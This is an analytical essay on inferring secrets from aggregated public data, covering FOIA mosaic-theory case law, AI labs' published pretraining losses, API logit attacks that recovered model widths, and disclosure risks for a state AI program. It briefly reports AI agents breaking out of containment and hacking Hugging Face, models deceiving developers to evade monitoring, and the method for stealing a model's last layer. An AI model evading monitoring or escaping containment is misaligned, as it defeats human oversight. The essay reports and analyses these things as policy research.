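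*Sims* was about a statute that specifically protected intelligence sources and methods, not Exemption 1, but its reasoning spread. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Justice Department refused to name hundreds of people it had detained, arguing that a full list could help al-Qaeda see how the investigation was going. A federal appeals court in Washington accepted this argument in 2003 by two votes to one. The dissenting judge thought the majority had relied on vague explanations. Just Security notes that the government has increasingly used the mosaic argument since 2001 to resist requests for information.

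### Pozen's criticism and the best reply

In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, accepted that the mosaic theory is essentially valid but objected to how agencies used it. They could make claims that nobody could disprove, which made the theory easy to abuse, and he wanted judges to examine it more closely.

Such claims are hard to disprove. Suppose there are 10,000 other public facts about an agency, an invented number that is surely too low. A newly released fact could combine with any two of them in almost 50 million ways. Nobody can check them all, so an agency can always say that one of them might be dangerous. Experience does not help much either. When nothing bad happens, the agency can say that secrecy worked if it withheld the fact, or that the enemy has not found the missing piece yet if it released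 a similar one.

An argument that applies to almost every fact gives a judge no way to distinguish between them. It is also useful to an agency that wants to hide something embarrassing. Charles Davis, a specialist in public records, told Defense Media Network in 2011 that the argument was so ambiguous that agencies could use it to withhold almost anything. He was disturbed that more of them were using it this way.

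The best reply is that judges don't know what auxiliary data an adversary has, so they are bad at recognizing which facts matter. For example, the published length of a power line in the Urals helped the CIA trace the line to an enrichment plant. If someone had sued for that number, a sensible judge would have thought it harmless.

But the Soviet authorities knew about the plant and still let a book print the number. An agency knows its own secrets better than a judge does, but it only partly knows what a foreign intelligence service has collected. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious, because a damaging release could end a career and an unnecessary refusal rarely does. The agency's knowledge justifies giving weight to its estimate of how likely an inference is, but does not excuse it from explaining what the inference would be. Officials who cannot describe anything the fact might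 reveal when combined with other facts know no more about the danger than the judge does.

### A test that judges could use

A judge could ask the agency to name the other pieces of information an adversary has or could realistically get, explain how combining them with the requested fact would reveal a secret, and describe the resulting damage. The agency should count only the damage that releasing this fact would add. The table shows what an agency might have written about three facts from earlier cases.

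| Requested fact | Other pieces | Inference | Added damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diplomat's entry in the State Department directory | The department's job categories and the entries of other staff | The person probably works for the CIA | Loss of cover, and danger to informants |
| A "Defense station" in the Norwegian phone book | Photographs of its antennas, and a handbook of military equipment | What the station listens to | The Soviet Union could hide or change its signals |
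| The length of a power line in the Urals | The *Ogonëk* photograph, journal articles and a map of the railroad | The line supplies the enrichment plant | The CIA could estimate the plant's output |

An agency could pass this test and still exaggerate. In the Norwegian example, a judge should ask how much the phone book would add to what the Soviet Union had already learned from its ships, aircraft and spies. But the judge would at least have a specific claim to question, and could ask an independent expert whether the inference works.

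The agency should usually give these answers to the judge in private, since publishing them would show the adversary what the compiled facts reveal. The lawsuit over the hydrogen bomb article showed how much public affidavits can give away. But the requester's lawyers can't challenge evidence they haven't seen, so a lawyer with a security clearance could argue the requester's side. Norway began doing something similar in 1999, when it gave wiretap targets secret defense lawyers at hearings. Gleditsch writes that some courts didn't make it easy for these lawyers to take part, so the arrangement needs proper support to work.

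The test would miss some dangerous facts. A Soviet official in 1958 could not have filled in the last row of the table, because he would not have known which photographs and articles the CIA had matched. The test should therefore require a realistic set of other pieces, but not proof that an adversary has them. If even that is too risky for a certain kind of information, Congress can protect the whole category by law, as it did with intelligence sources. Such a law is blunt, but it lets voters see which kinds of information the government is withholding.

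No leading decision under the Freedom of Information Act seems to require all three answers. Courts generally want a reasonably specific affidavit and a logical or plausible explanation of the harm, which an agency can often provide without naming the other pieces. The nearest thing to a stricter rule comes from a 2002 case about deportation hearings rather than records requests. A federal appeals court in Cincinnati refused to let the government close a whole class of hearings on the mosaic argument, and insisted on specific reasons for closing each one. Another appeals court, in Philadelphia, accepted the same argument a few weeks later.

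Judges sometimes reject an agency's explanation. In *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019), the requester wanted to know what the FBI thought about the mosaic argument and how it might use it. The D.C. Circuit overturned a ruling in the FBI's favor because the bureau had not adequately explained how it decided which files were relevant. The court ruled on the search for records, not the mosaic argument, but it asked the FBI for the kind of explanation that agencies using that argument often avoid giving.

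## What published figures and model outputs have revealed about AI companies

Among the organizations outsiders can study, AI companies are the most similar to a state AI program. They hide their training methods and model designs from rivals, but they publish some figures and sell access to their models. Outsiders have used both to learn things the companies had not announced. In 2024 two research teams worked out an undisclosed dimension of commercial models from their outputs. In November 2026 other researchers used figures that OpenAI had just released to calculate how much its progress had sped up.

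### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI released the pretraining losses of its models back to GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that AI developers use pretraining loss to set common limits, and pass each limit only once they could monitor their models well enough. Pachocki admitted that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

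A base model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains how loss is calculated from these probabilities, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". If that was 50%, the loss on that token is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. If it was 25%, the loss is about 1.39. Pretraining loss is the average loss over all the tokens in a test text, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that average.

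According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's test text is internal computer code that it keeps out of training. The table shows OpenAI's losses as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical probability that the model assigned to the correct next token.

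| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Small changes in loss can therefore go with large changes in what a model can do, which makes the figures interesting to a rival.

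### Why a faster fall was surprising

Scaling laws are formulas that researchers have fitted to many training runs. They predict how the loss falls as a developer uses more computing, and a common form is:

loss = *E* + *A* ÷ *C*^α

*C* is the amount of computing, *E* is the lowest possible loss, and *A* and α are numbers that researchers estimate from experiments. *E* is above zero because some of any text is unpredictable. Each further reduction of the same size takes more computing than the last. With invented values of 0.5 for *E* and 0.15 for α, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 21 times as much computing. Reducing it again to 0.61 would take about 310 times as much as reaching 0.76.

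A developer whose computing grows by a steady factor each year should see its loss fall more and more slowly, but OpenAI's loss had started to fall faster.

### METR's calculation

Two days after OpenAI's release, three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, quantified the change in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). They plotted the losses OpenAI had given for 13 models against the models' release dates. They then fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, with a breakpoint in February 2026.

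The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or about 7.1 times as fast. The chart includes OpenAI's unreleased internal model, but the fit does not.

A rival could also use the chart to estimate roughly when a developer will reach the range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities. A developer at a loss of 0.76 would reach 0.70 in less than five months at the new pace (0.06 ÷ 0.156 years), but would need almost three years at the old pace. The shorter estimate depends on the new pace lasting, and a few months of data are a weak basis for assuming that it will.

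### How solid is "seven times"?

The acceleration is easy to see, but the early slope is so small that a slight error in it changes the ratio a lot. The ratio would be about 5 if the loss had really fallen by 0.03 a year before the break, and above 10 if it had fallen by 0.015.

The early decline was also very uneven. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the loss dropped by 0.08, more than the fitted line falls over the whole period from late 2022 to early 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that the loss then hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, which scored about as well as GPT-5.5 in 2026. A line fitted only to record-setting models would include GPT-4.5 and skip the weaker ones that followed it, so the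 early slope would probably be steeper and the ratio smaller.

Mowshowitz also raises a concern about tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. If the new tokenizer used 3% fewer tokens for the same code, the loss would rise from 0.88 to 0.907 with no change in the model's ability. That increase is larger than a year's improvement at the old pace. Such an error would hide some of the early progress and exaggerate the break.

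The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the whole curve was an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI admits it used a small amount of test text. Release dates are also imperfect data, because a company can hold one finished model for months and release the next quickly.

### Did OpenAI find a new method?

The break shows that something changed, but it has several possible explanations. Loss can fall because a developer used more computing or found better methods. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* tried to separate the two using 231 models, which required estimates of each model's size and the computing used to train it. OpenAI's chart has dates rather than computing on its horizontal axis, so Raschka wished for a version that showed computing.

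The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that the jump has a mundane explanation that matches what people already knew. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI could then have fixed its problems, applied its backlog of ideas and used computing it already had within a few months.

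This would produce a sharp bend without any single breakthrough or AI speeding up the research. The new pace would also be temporary, since a company can work through a backlog only once. The commenter did not claim to know that this was right, but argued that METR should have treated it as the default explanation. That seems fair. The chart is much better evidence about OpenAI's timeline than about its methods, though someone who could estimate the computing from another source would learn more about the methods from it.

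### Conclusions that went further than OpenAI's

OpenAI said that its losses had fallen steeply in 2026, so METR mostly added a ratio and a date. Other readers extracted information that the company had less reason to publicize.

Mowshowitz concluded that from 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from reasoning models and other training after pretraining. A competitor who had worried in 2025 that OpenAI had a much better base model in reserve would have wanted to know this. By November 2026 the information was partly out of date, which is probably one reason OpenAI could release it without much risk.

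The commenter gw combined the chart's labels with other reports to guess that about five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2's base model, and that this base model, or an unreleased model built on it, had solved a famous mathematical problem. This linkage depends on several guesses being right.

Every other developer also learned from the release that large gains from pretraining were still possible. Raschka welcomed it as rare support from a closed company for the view that pretraining had not reached a plateau. A company deciding whether to pay for a bigger training run could use that fact without knowing anything about OpenAI's methods.

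### What Anthropic's curve added

On December 4, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic published its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praised OpenAI's release and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Readers could not tell which company was ahead by putting the two curves on one chart, because each company tests its models on its own code, and one company's code may be easier to predict. The companies also use different tokenizers. Davidmanheim (2026) noted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token.

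Suppose two models predict the same file. The first splits it into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.80 per token, for a total of 800. The second splits it into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.65, for a total of 845. The second model has the better published figure, its average loss per token, but its higher total means it predicted the file less well. Dividing each total by the number of characters in the file would fix this problem, but the companies would still need to use the same file.

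The shapes of the companies' loss curves are easier to compare than the losses themselves. A tokenizer that makes every loss 20% lower also makes every slope 20% lower, so the ratio between a late slope and an early one stays the same. As long as neither company changed its test partway through, outsiders can look at whether and when each curve bends, which makes it easier to tell who has just sped up than who is ahead.

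Kaplan's post also made it possible to compare two OpenAI models. The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, both have a loss near 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. o1's extra ability must have come after pretraining. The matching losses also suggest that OpenAI built both on the same base model or on very similar ones, but OpenAI's losses changed so little in those years that two unrelated models could also have had similar losses.

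This seriously limits what loss reveals about a developer's progress. Kaplan stresses that the limit does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good answers. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much a rival would miss by watching only the loss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, ability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the ability of the best such models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). Ivanov was unsure whether this held for the secretive leading companies.

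There is also a mismatch in the other direction, because OpenAI's loss shows a sharp break in 2026 but two general indexes of AI ability don't. In a December 5 note, METR researchers suggested differences in how well models use many output tokens as an explanation, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR presented this as a hypothesis and had reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

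### Redacted evidence and unnamed models

Anthropic had been more cautious a month earlier, when it let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research but kept the right to remove confidential information from the published report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could "accelerate other AI developers".

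The remaining material included a chart of ability scores that identified some unreleased models by number instead of name. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) compared them with Anthropic's public models. Two of the numbered models had the same dates as public ones, and the scores in each pair differed by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. dprkay took each pair to be different versions of the same base model. A third numbered model, "Model 4", was probably from Anthropic's largest family, Mythos, given its high score and its date.

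Nobody outside the company has shown whether these guesses are correct, but an amateur made them with very little effort, relying mostly on the chart's exact dates. If the chart had given only the quarter in which Anthropic finished each model, several public models might have matched each number.

METR disclosed that there were redactions and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table gives competitors a short list of topics to wonder about, but readers could not have judged METR's conclusions without it.

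### How outputs revealed the width of commercial models

In March 2024 two teams published work showing that part of the design of commercial models could be calculated from their outputs. Both used a theorem of linear algebra, much as the physicist G. I. Taylor used a known physical law to estimate the energy of the Trinity explosion.

A language model turns the text it has read into a list of numbers. The length of this list, called the model's hidden dimension or width, was usually a few thousand in the models of that time. The last layer multiplies the list by a fixed table of numbers to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary, which might contain 100,000 tokens. The model therefore calculates all 100,000 scores from only a few thousand numbers.

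A model's outputs can vary in only as many independent directions as its hidden layer has numbers, so anyone with enough detailed outputs can infer the layer's width. A paint shop that mixes every color from three pigments has the same limitation. Someone could measure each color with a hundred different light sensors, but the hundred readings could vary in only three independent ways. With enough samples, that person could infer that the shop used three pigments without seeing the back room.

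In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used the outputs of two small, old OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, to recover each model's whole last layer, apart from differences that don't affect the outputs. This cost less than $20 and showed that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. The researchers also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ran the free version of ChatGPT at the time, and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000.

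The widths that the new work measured for Ada and Babbage were not very surprising. In 2021 the research group EleutherAI had guessed the two models' sizes by comparing their test scores with those in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, which listed the width of a model of each size.

OpenAI had never published the design of GPT-3.5 Turbo. It confirmed the model's width to one team of researchers but asked them not to print it, so they published without it. Three days later, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson et al., 2024) estimated the width at about 4,096, using queries that cost less than $1,000.

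A model's width alone does not determine its size. A common approximation for a standard model with *L* layers and width *h* is 12*Lh*² parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. For a width of 4,096, this gives about 6.4 billion parameters with 32 layers and 16 billion with 80. The formula fails for designs that use only some of their parameters on each token. Finlayson and colleagues thought 7 billion was the likeliest size for a conventional design because most known models of that width had about that many parameters.

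OpenAI and Google responded by making it harder to obtain the detailed scores that the calculation needed. This also hurt some researchers and software developers who had relied on the same features for legitimate work. The attack recovered only the last layer, and neither team showed how to recover the rest of a large commercial model.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson et al., 2025) showed that a model's outputs lie on the surface of a many-dimensional ellipse whose shape is particular to that model. Someone with sufficiently detailed outputs could check which model produced them, and imitating the shape without the model's parameters is impractical. Inferences from outputs can expose a company's design to rivals, but they can also let customers check that the company is supplying the model it advertises.

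Width is only one design choice, and may not be the most important. In September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) discussed rumors that OpenAI's new model was a looped transformer, which passes data through some of the same layers several times. Knowing the width of the last layer would not show whether those rumors were true.

### Reasoning models after o1

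On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that the model did better with more of this training and with more time to reason. It did not explain the training in enough detail for others to reproduce it. It also hid the full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage, though it published a few complete examples.

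Competitors followed quickly.

| Date | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI |
| November 20, 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek (China) |
| November 28, 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba (China) |
| December 19, 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google |
| January 20, 2025 | R1, with downloadable weights and a paper | DeepSeek |
| January 20, 2025 | Kimi k1.5, with a paper | Moonshot AI (China) |

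DeepSeek released its first preview ten weeks after o1's. Its full model followed two months later and scored 79.8% on a high school mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for the finished version of o1.

OpenAI's published chart of o1's results gave competitors little technical help. It showed accuracy rising as the model used more computing, plotted on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the amount of computing. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* shows that brute force can produce a similar chart. A program with a 2% chance of guessing the right answer on each try has about an 18% chance of finding it within 10 tries and an 87% chance within 100. The paper's guess that o1 did better than brute force rested mainly on how long the model had taken to develop, since the data offered little support for it.

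DeepSeek's account suggests that it had to find the method itself. In its January paper, DeepSeek credited o1 with showing that longer reasoning improved results, but called the question of how to achieve this unsolved. Many outsiders suspected OpenAI of grading each step of the reasoning or searching through a tree of possible steps. DeepSeek tried both and reported that neither worked well for it. It succeeded with a much simpler approach, rewarding the model mainly for correct final answers and letting it learn to reason at length.

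Mark Chen, then OpenAI's senior vice president of research, responded to DeepSeek's detailed paper by saying that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. His compliment officially confirmed to the paper's readers that part of it resembled what OpenAI had done.

### Did the news itself help?

DeepSeek had a head start, so the short interval between o1 and R1 does not prove that the announcement was enough. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, along with results on mathematics problems. The press had reported on a secret reasoning project at OpenAI as early as November 2023. DeepSeek might have reached R1 in 2025 without o1, though perhaps not by January.

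Moonshot provides better evidence. After the release of Kimi k1.5, Moonshot researcher Flood Sung wrote that the company had known for more than a year that long chains of reasoning worked, from experiments in which a small model did arithmetic. It had prioritized handling long inputs instead, largely because of cost. The idea seemed more valuable after o1.

News of a success can help a competitor even if it learns no details. As an invented example, suppose a project costs $20 million and would be worth $100 million if it worked. A company that gives it a 10% chance expects to get back $10 million, so it doesn't start. If a rival's success raises that estimate to 70%, the expected value becomes $70 million and the company goes ahead. The news can have this effect only on a company that already has the skills and money for the project.

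Competitors could also learn from o1 itself. In November 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that a model trained on tens of thousands of examples obtained through o1 beat o1-preview on a mathematics test. The team had spent the previous month trying to rediscover OpenAI's method and publishing its progress. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence of DeepSeek training on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. If a state program announced a success but let nobody use its model, rivals would learn of the success but have no outputs to train on.

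Some capable developers took longer than four months to catch up. A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that a pseudonymous blogger began in 2024, uses public test scores to date when each company's progress sped up. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, around the time of its first reasoning models, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. The blogger suggests that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reasoning training, but Anthropic got it later.

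If so, Anthropic needed about a year longer than OpenAI, even though it had read the same announcement and, from January 2025, DeepSeek's paper. The scores are sparse and noisy, and many people instead attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI helping with its research. To tell which explanation is right, a rival would need to know what Anthropic changed in its training, and it can't learn that from the public scores.

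## Which disclosures by a state AI program could reveal locations, methods or timelines

A government that ran its own frontier AI project would have to decide what to tell the public about it. The closest precedents are laws that require AI companies to document their systems and report accidents. These laws cover some of the information a state project might disclose, such as computing and energy use, but companies report most of the figures only to regulators.

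### What AI companies already have to disclose

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation that includes energy use, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice can record this information on the *Model Documentation Form*. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, can request items from the form, but it must state a legal basis and purpose and keep the answers confidential. National authorities must go through the AI Office and often get less detail.

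| Item | What the AI Office can see | What national authorities can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Days of training and days of chip use, to at least one significant figure | A range, such as 1–3 months |
| Computing used for training | At least two significant figures | The order of magnitude, such as 10²⁴ |
| Energy used for training | At least two significant figures | The same |
| Amount of data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure |
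| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | A range, such as 100–500 billion |

The energy figure can be used to recover much of the precision that rounding removes from the computing figure. Suppose a developer reports only the power of ten, so that 10²⁵ operations could mean anything from 10²⁵ to just under 10²⁶. A national authority sees that figure and an energy use of 24,000 megawatt-hours. If the chips perform 3 × 10¹¹ operations per joule (an assumed value), the model took about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Even if the assumed efficiency is off by a third in either direction, the range is only 1.7 to 3.5 × 10²⁵. Developers who don't know their energy use may estimate it from the computing, and they describe their method on the same form, so the authority can run the calculation backwards.

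The figures developers give the AI Office also reveal how many chips they used. The form's example lists 90 days of training, 400,000 chip-days on Nvidia A100s and 200,000 on H100s. Dividing by 90 gives an average of about 4,400 A100s and 2,200 H100s. This does no harm while the figures stay with a regulator, but a state program that published the same items would reveal roughly how many chips it used, which the form's headings don't suggest.

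The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, comes closer to a public total. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The individual reports are exempt from the public records law, but each year the office must send the governor and legislature a report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The first annual report is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

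SB 53 sets a high bar for what counts as an incident. Theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The only other incidents are harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the state said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

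The rules may soon change. In November, the Governor of California announced recommendations to expand incident reporting, but they are not yet law (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). New York and Illinois have passed their own incident-reporting laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In July, Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) warned that the proposed federal Great American AI Act would override state AI laws.

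Citizens wouldn't learn much about a secret government AI program from the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53. The AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. SB 53 doesn't count risks from lawful federal activity as catastrophic risks, and it doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

People who propose state AI projects have their own reasons to want disclosure. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* recommends an international project to build artificial general intelligence. It would be modeled largely on Intelsat, the organization that several governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. One of the project's two main aims is to make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. Partner governments could hardly check this without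 regular figures on who was using the project's computers and for what. They could get those figures in confidence, as the AI Office does, but the leading country's own citizens would see them only if they were published.

There seems to be no public record of anyone inferring a state AI program's secrets from its published totals, so the comparisons with historical cases that follow are analogies. They show that this kind of inference has worked before, but they don't show that it would work on an AI program.

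### Total spending

A single yearly spending total would reveal little about where the program is or how it works. It would reveal more about the timeline, because a program pays for chips and buildings before it can use them.

Suppose a program spends $10 billion in each of two years and $25 billion in the third. A rival might assume that running costs stayed the same and that each chip costs $50,000, including its share of the building. The extra $15 billion would then pay for 300,000 chips. But the money could instead have gone to land, a long power contract or another agency's computers, so the estimate would be rough. Chipmakers' accounts and construction contracts could help the rival tell which explanation was right. If the estimate was right, the rival might have a year's warning before the chips were running.

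The US government has published a total for its national intelligence budget every year since 2007, without a breakdown by agency. That is probably a good precedent for a state AI program. Legislators and voters need to know what a program costs to judge whether it is worth the money, and a yearly total gives them most of the information they need.

### Electricity

What an electricity figure reveals depends on how finely the program divides it. Regional totals could expose a data center by making its region stand out from the others, much as joggers in the Syrian desert stood out on Strava's map. Monthly or quarterly totals could show when the program started using its machines more heavily. A single yearly national total would mostly reveal the program's size.

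The closest case is the CIA's estimate of the power going to Soviet nuclear plants. A rival with modern data centers could interpret an AI program's power figure the same way, by comparing it with its own sites, though it would need to know which chips the program used.

People who share a grid with a large data center have good reason to ask about its electricity use, since it could affect their bills and the reliability of their supply. But they need regional figures, which are the most revealing. A national total is safer to disclose but doesn't show whether the local grid can meet demand.

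### Chips

The number of chips limits how large a model the program can train in a given time. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would take about 29 days to pass SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The speed of most commercial chips is public, but an observer would have to guess what share of it the program achieves in practice.

This calculation gives a limit but doesn't reveal the program's plans. The program might divide its chips among many small experiments or use them to run finished models for other agencies. A breakdown by type of chip would reveal more, because the choice of hardware is part of the method. For instance, if a program suddenly bought many chips designed for running models, a rival might guess that it was moving from training to large-scale use.

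Disclosures about a state AI program's chips can reasonably be compared to Heine's reports on American aircraft factories. Germany learned from them how many planes companies could make, which is useful to an enemy even without the designs. The chip disclosures would also let the public check for waste, such as thousands of expensive chips sitting in storage, and see whether the program was taking chips that universities and companies needed.

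### Number of sites

If a state AI program publishes its number of sites, a rival could use the count to know when to stop looking. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a list of eight suspected data centers and is confident that it includes all of the real ones. If the program says it has five, the suspected sites have, on average, a five in eight chance of being real. Once the service rules out three of them, it can infer from the official count that the other five are real.

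A change in the number of sites would also help an observer locate them. If the number rose from five to six in spring, the observer could look for a large building that opened at about that time, much like matching an annual report to a building permit. The method depends on what the program counts as a site, which might include one rented floor of a commercial data center but exclude a backup facility.

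The closest analogy is the blurring on Yandex Maps, which showed analysts where to look and gave them something like an official list of sensitive sites. A bare count of sites reveals much less. But it also has less public value than the other totals, because residents want to know whether a site is near them, not how many the country has. The count could also be useful to a rival that already has a list of suspected sites, so it looks like the easiest total to leave out.

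### Headcount

In February 2025, reporters found that a US government website displayed figures intelligence officials considered secret. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, had launched a site where anyone could look up agencies' headcounts, budgets and average staff ages. A note said the database left out intelligence agencies, but HuffPost's *Elon Musk’s DOGE Posts Classified Data On Its New Website* reported that it included the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and maintains US spy satellites. HuffPost searched for all 18 members of the US intelligence community and found data only for the NRO.

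Two Senate aides told HuffPost that the NRO's headcount and budget were classified, although intelligence officials had debated whether they should be. The aides worried that adversaries could use the figures to estimate how highly the United States prioritized certain kinds of intelligence. The White House denied that DOGE had shared classified information. In ABC News' *DOGE data release criticized by intel community*, an administration official said that the data dated from the Biden administration and came from the Office of Personnel Management, and that the headcount had already been on that agency's website.

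Both sides could be partly right, because one agency can publish a number that another still classifies. But the official's explanation covered only the headcount, not the budget. The headcount may also have been too low, since DOGE's note said its workforce data excluded the military, and some of the NRO's staff are military. Intelligence employees also gave weak evidence that the figures were accurate by telling reporters they were secret.

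John Cohen, who had run intelligence at the Department of Homeland Security, told ABC News that releasing any details about intelligence staff put their safety at risk. It is hard to see how a single total would do so, since it does not identify anyone. Mick Mulroy, a former CIA officer, made the stronger point to ABC that adversaries wanted to know how much the country invested in intelligence. Neither news outlet reported that anyone had used the figures to cause harm.

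For a state AI program, too, a single headcount for the whole organization would reveal little beyond its scale. A breakdown by town or profession would be riskier. The Norwegian activist who located intelligence stations used the number of votes cast in a union's local sections, and a table of AI staff by town could similarly reveal where the program operates. A table by profession might reveal a method, for instance if the program hired 200 chip designers in a year. An observer could combine either table with job advertisements and online career histories.

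At least one breakdown would be useful to the public, the share of staff who work on safety and security. A program could publish that percentage without saying where those people work.

### Training runs

A program might publish how many large models it trained in a year, or announce each training run above a certain size. Either would give rivals part of the timeline directly. If the announcement also gave the run's length and the type and number of chips, rivals could calculate the amount of computing used, as with the figures on the EU form.

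News that a training run had succeeded could matter more than the date of the run. If a state program announced that it had trained a model with ten times as much computing as any before it, and planned to do so again, the announcement might encourage rivals to train larger models of their own, just as o1 encouraged some of OpenAI's competitors to invest in reasoning models. A run that stopped early would suggest that something had gone wrong, but rivals could not tell whether a cooling system had broken or an idea had failed.

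Citizens also have more to gain from this disclosure than from most. Before a run finishes, legislators can still ask what the model is for and what safeguards the program has, or refuse to fund the next stage. A notice after the run is less useful for this kind of oversight. Training runs are therefore one of the hardest cases, because the public and a rival want the same information at the same time.

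### Pretraining loss and test scores

METR used OpenAI's figures for model loss to date a sharp acceleration in the company's progress. Rivals could do the same with a state program's figures if the test had not changed and they knew each model's date.

Test scores can reveal more about method than loss can, if a program publishes them for several subjects. If scores in mathematics jumped while the others stayed flat, rivals might guess that the program had found a better way to train on problems with checkable answers. Selective publication is also risky. If the program reported scores on cyberattacks for three years and then stopped, a rival might infer that the scores had become alarming, just as Georgy Flyorov inferred from the missing papers on fission that bomb research had begun.

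Nobody outside a secret program could try its models, so published scores might be the public's only evidence of how capable they were. Most people would learn little from a score such as a loss of 0.76. A plain statement that a model could now do a certain kind of dangerous task would be more useful to them, and probably less useful to a rival trying to plot the program's progress.

### Safety incidents

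Incident counts are usually small, which makes them hard to anonymize. Only a handful of companies train the largest models, and SB 53 sets no minimum number of incidents or companies for California's yearly report. If the report mentioned one case of a model deceiving its developer, and one company had publicly described such a case that year, readers could easily connect the two. An amateur identified some of Anthropic's numbered models similarly, by matching their dates with those of public models.

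If a single state program reported its own incidents, removing the developer's name would not hide the source. The descriptions could also reveal locations, methods and timelines. A report of an injury at a data center might match a local newspaper story that gives the location. An account of how a model got past its monitoring would describe part of the monitoring system. A report that a model hacked its way out of a secure network would show that the program already had a model capable of doing so.

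SB 53 bars the state from including anything in its reports that would compromise national security, trade secrets or cybersecurity. This protects the details, but the omission itself could be revealing. If a report gave a total of six incidents and described only five, readers would wonder why the sixth was left out.

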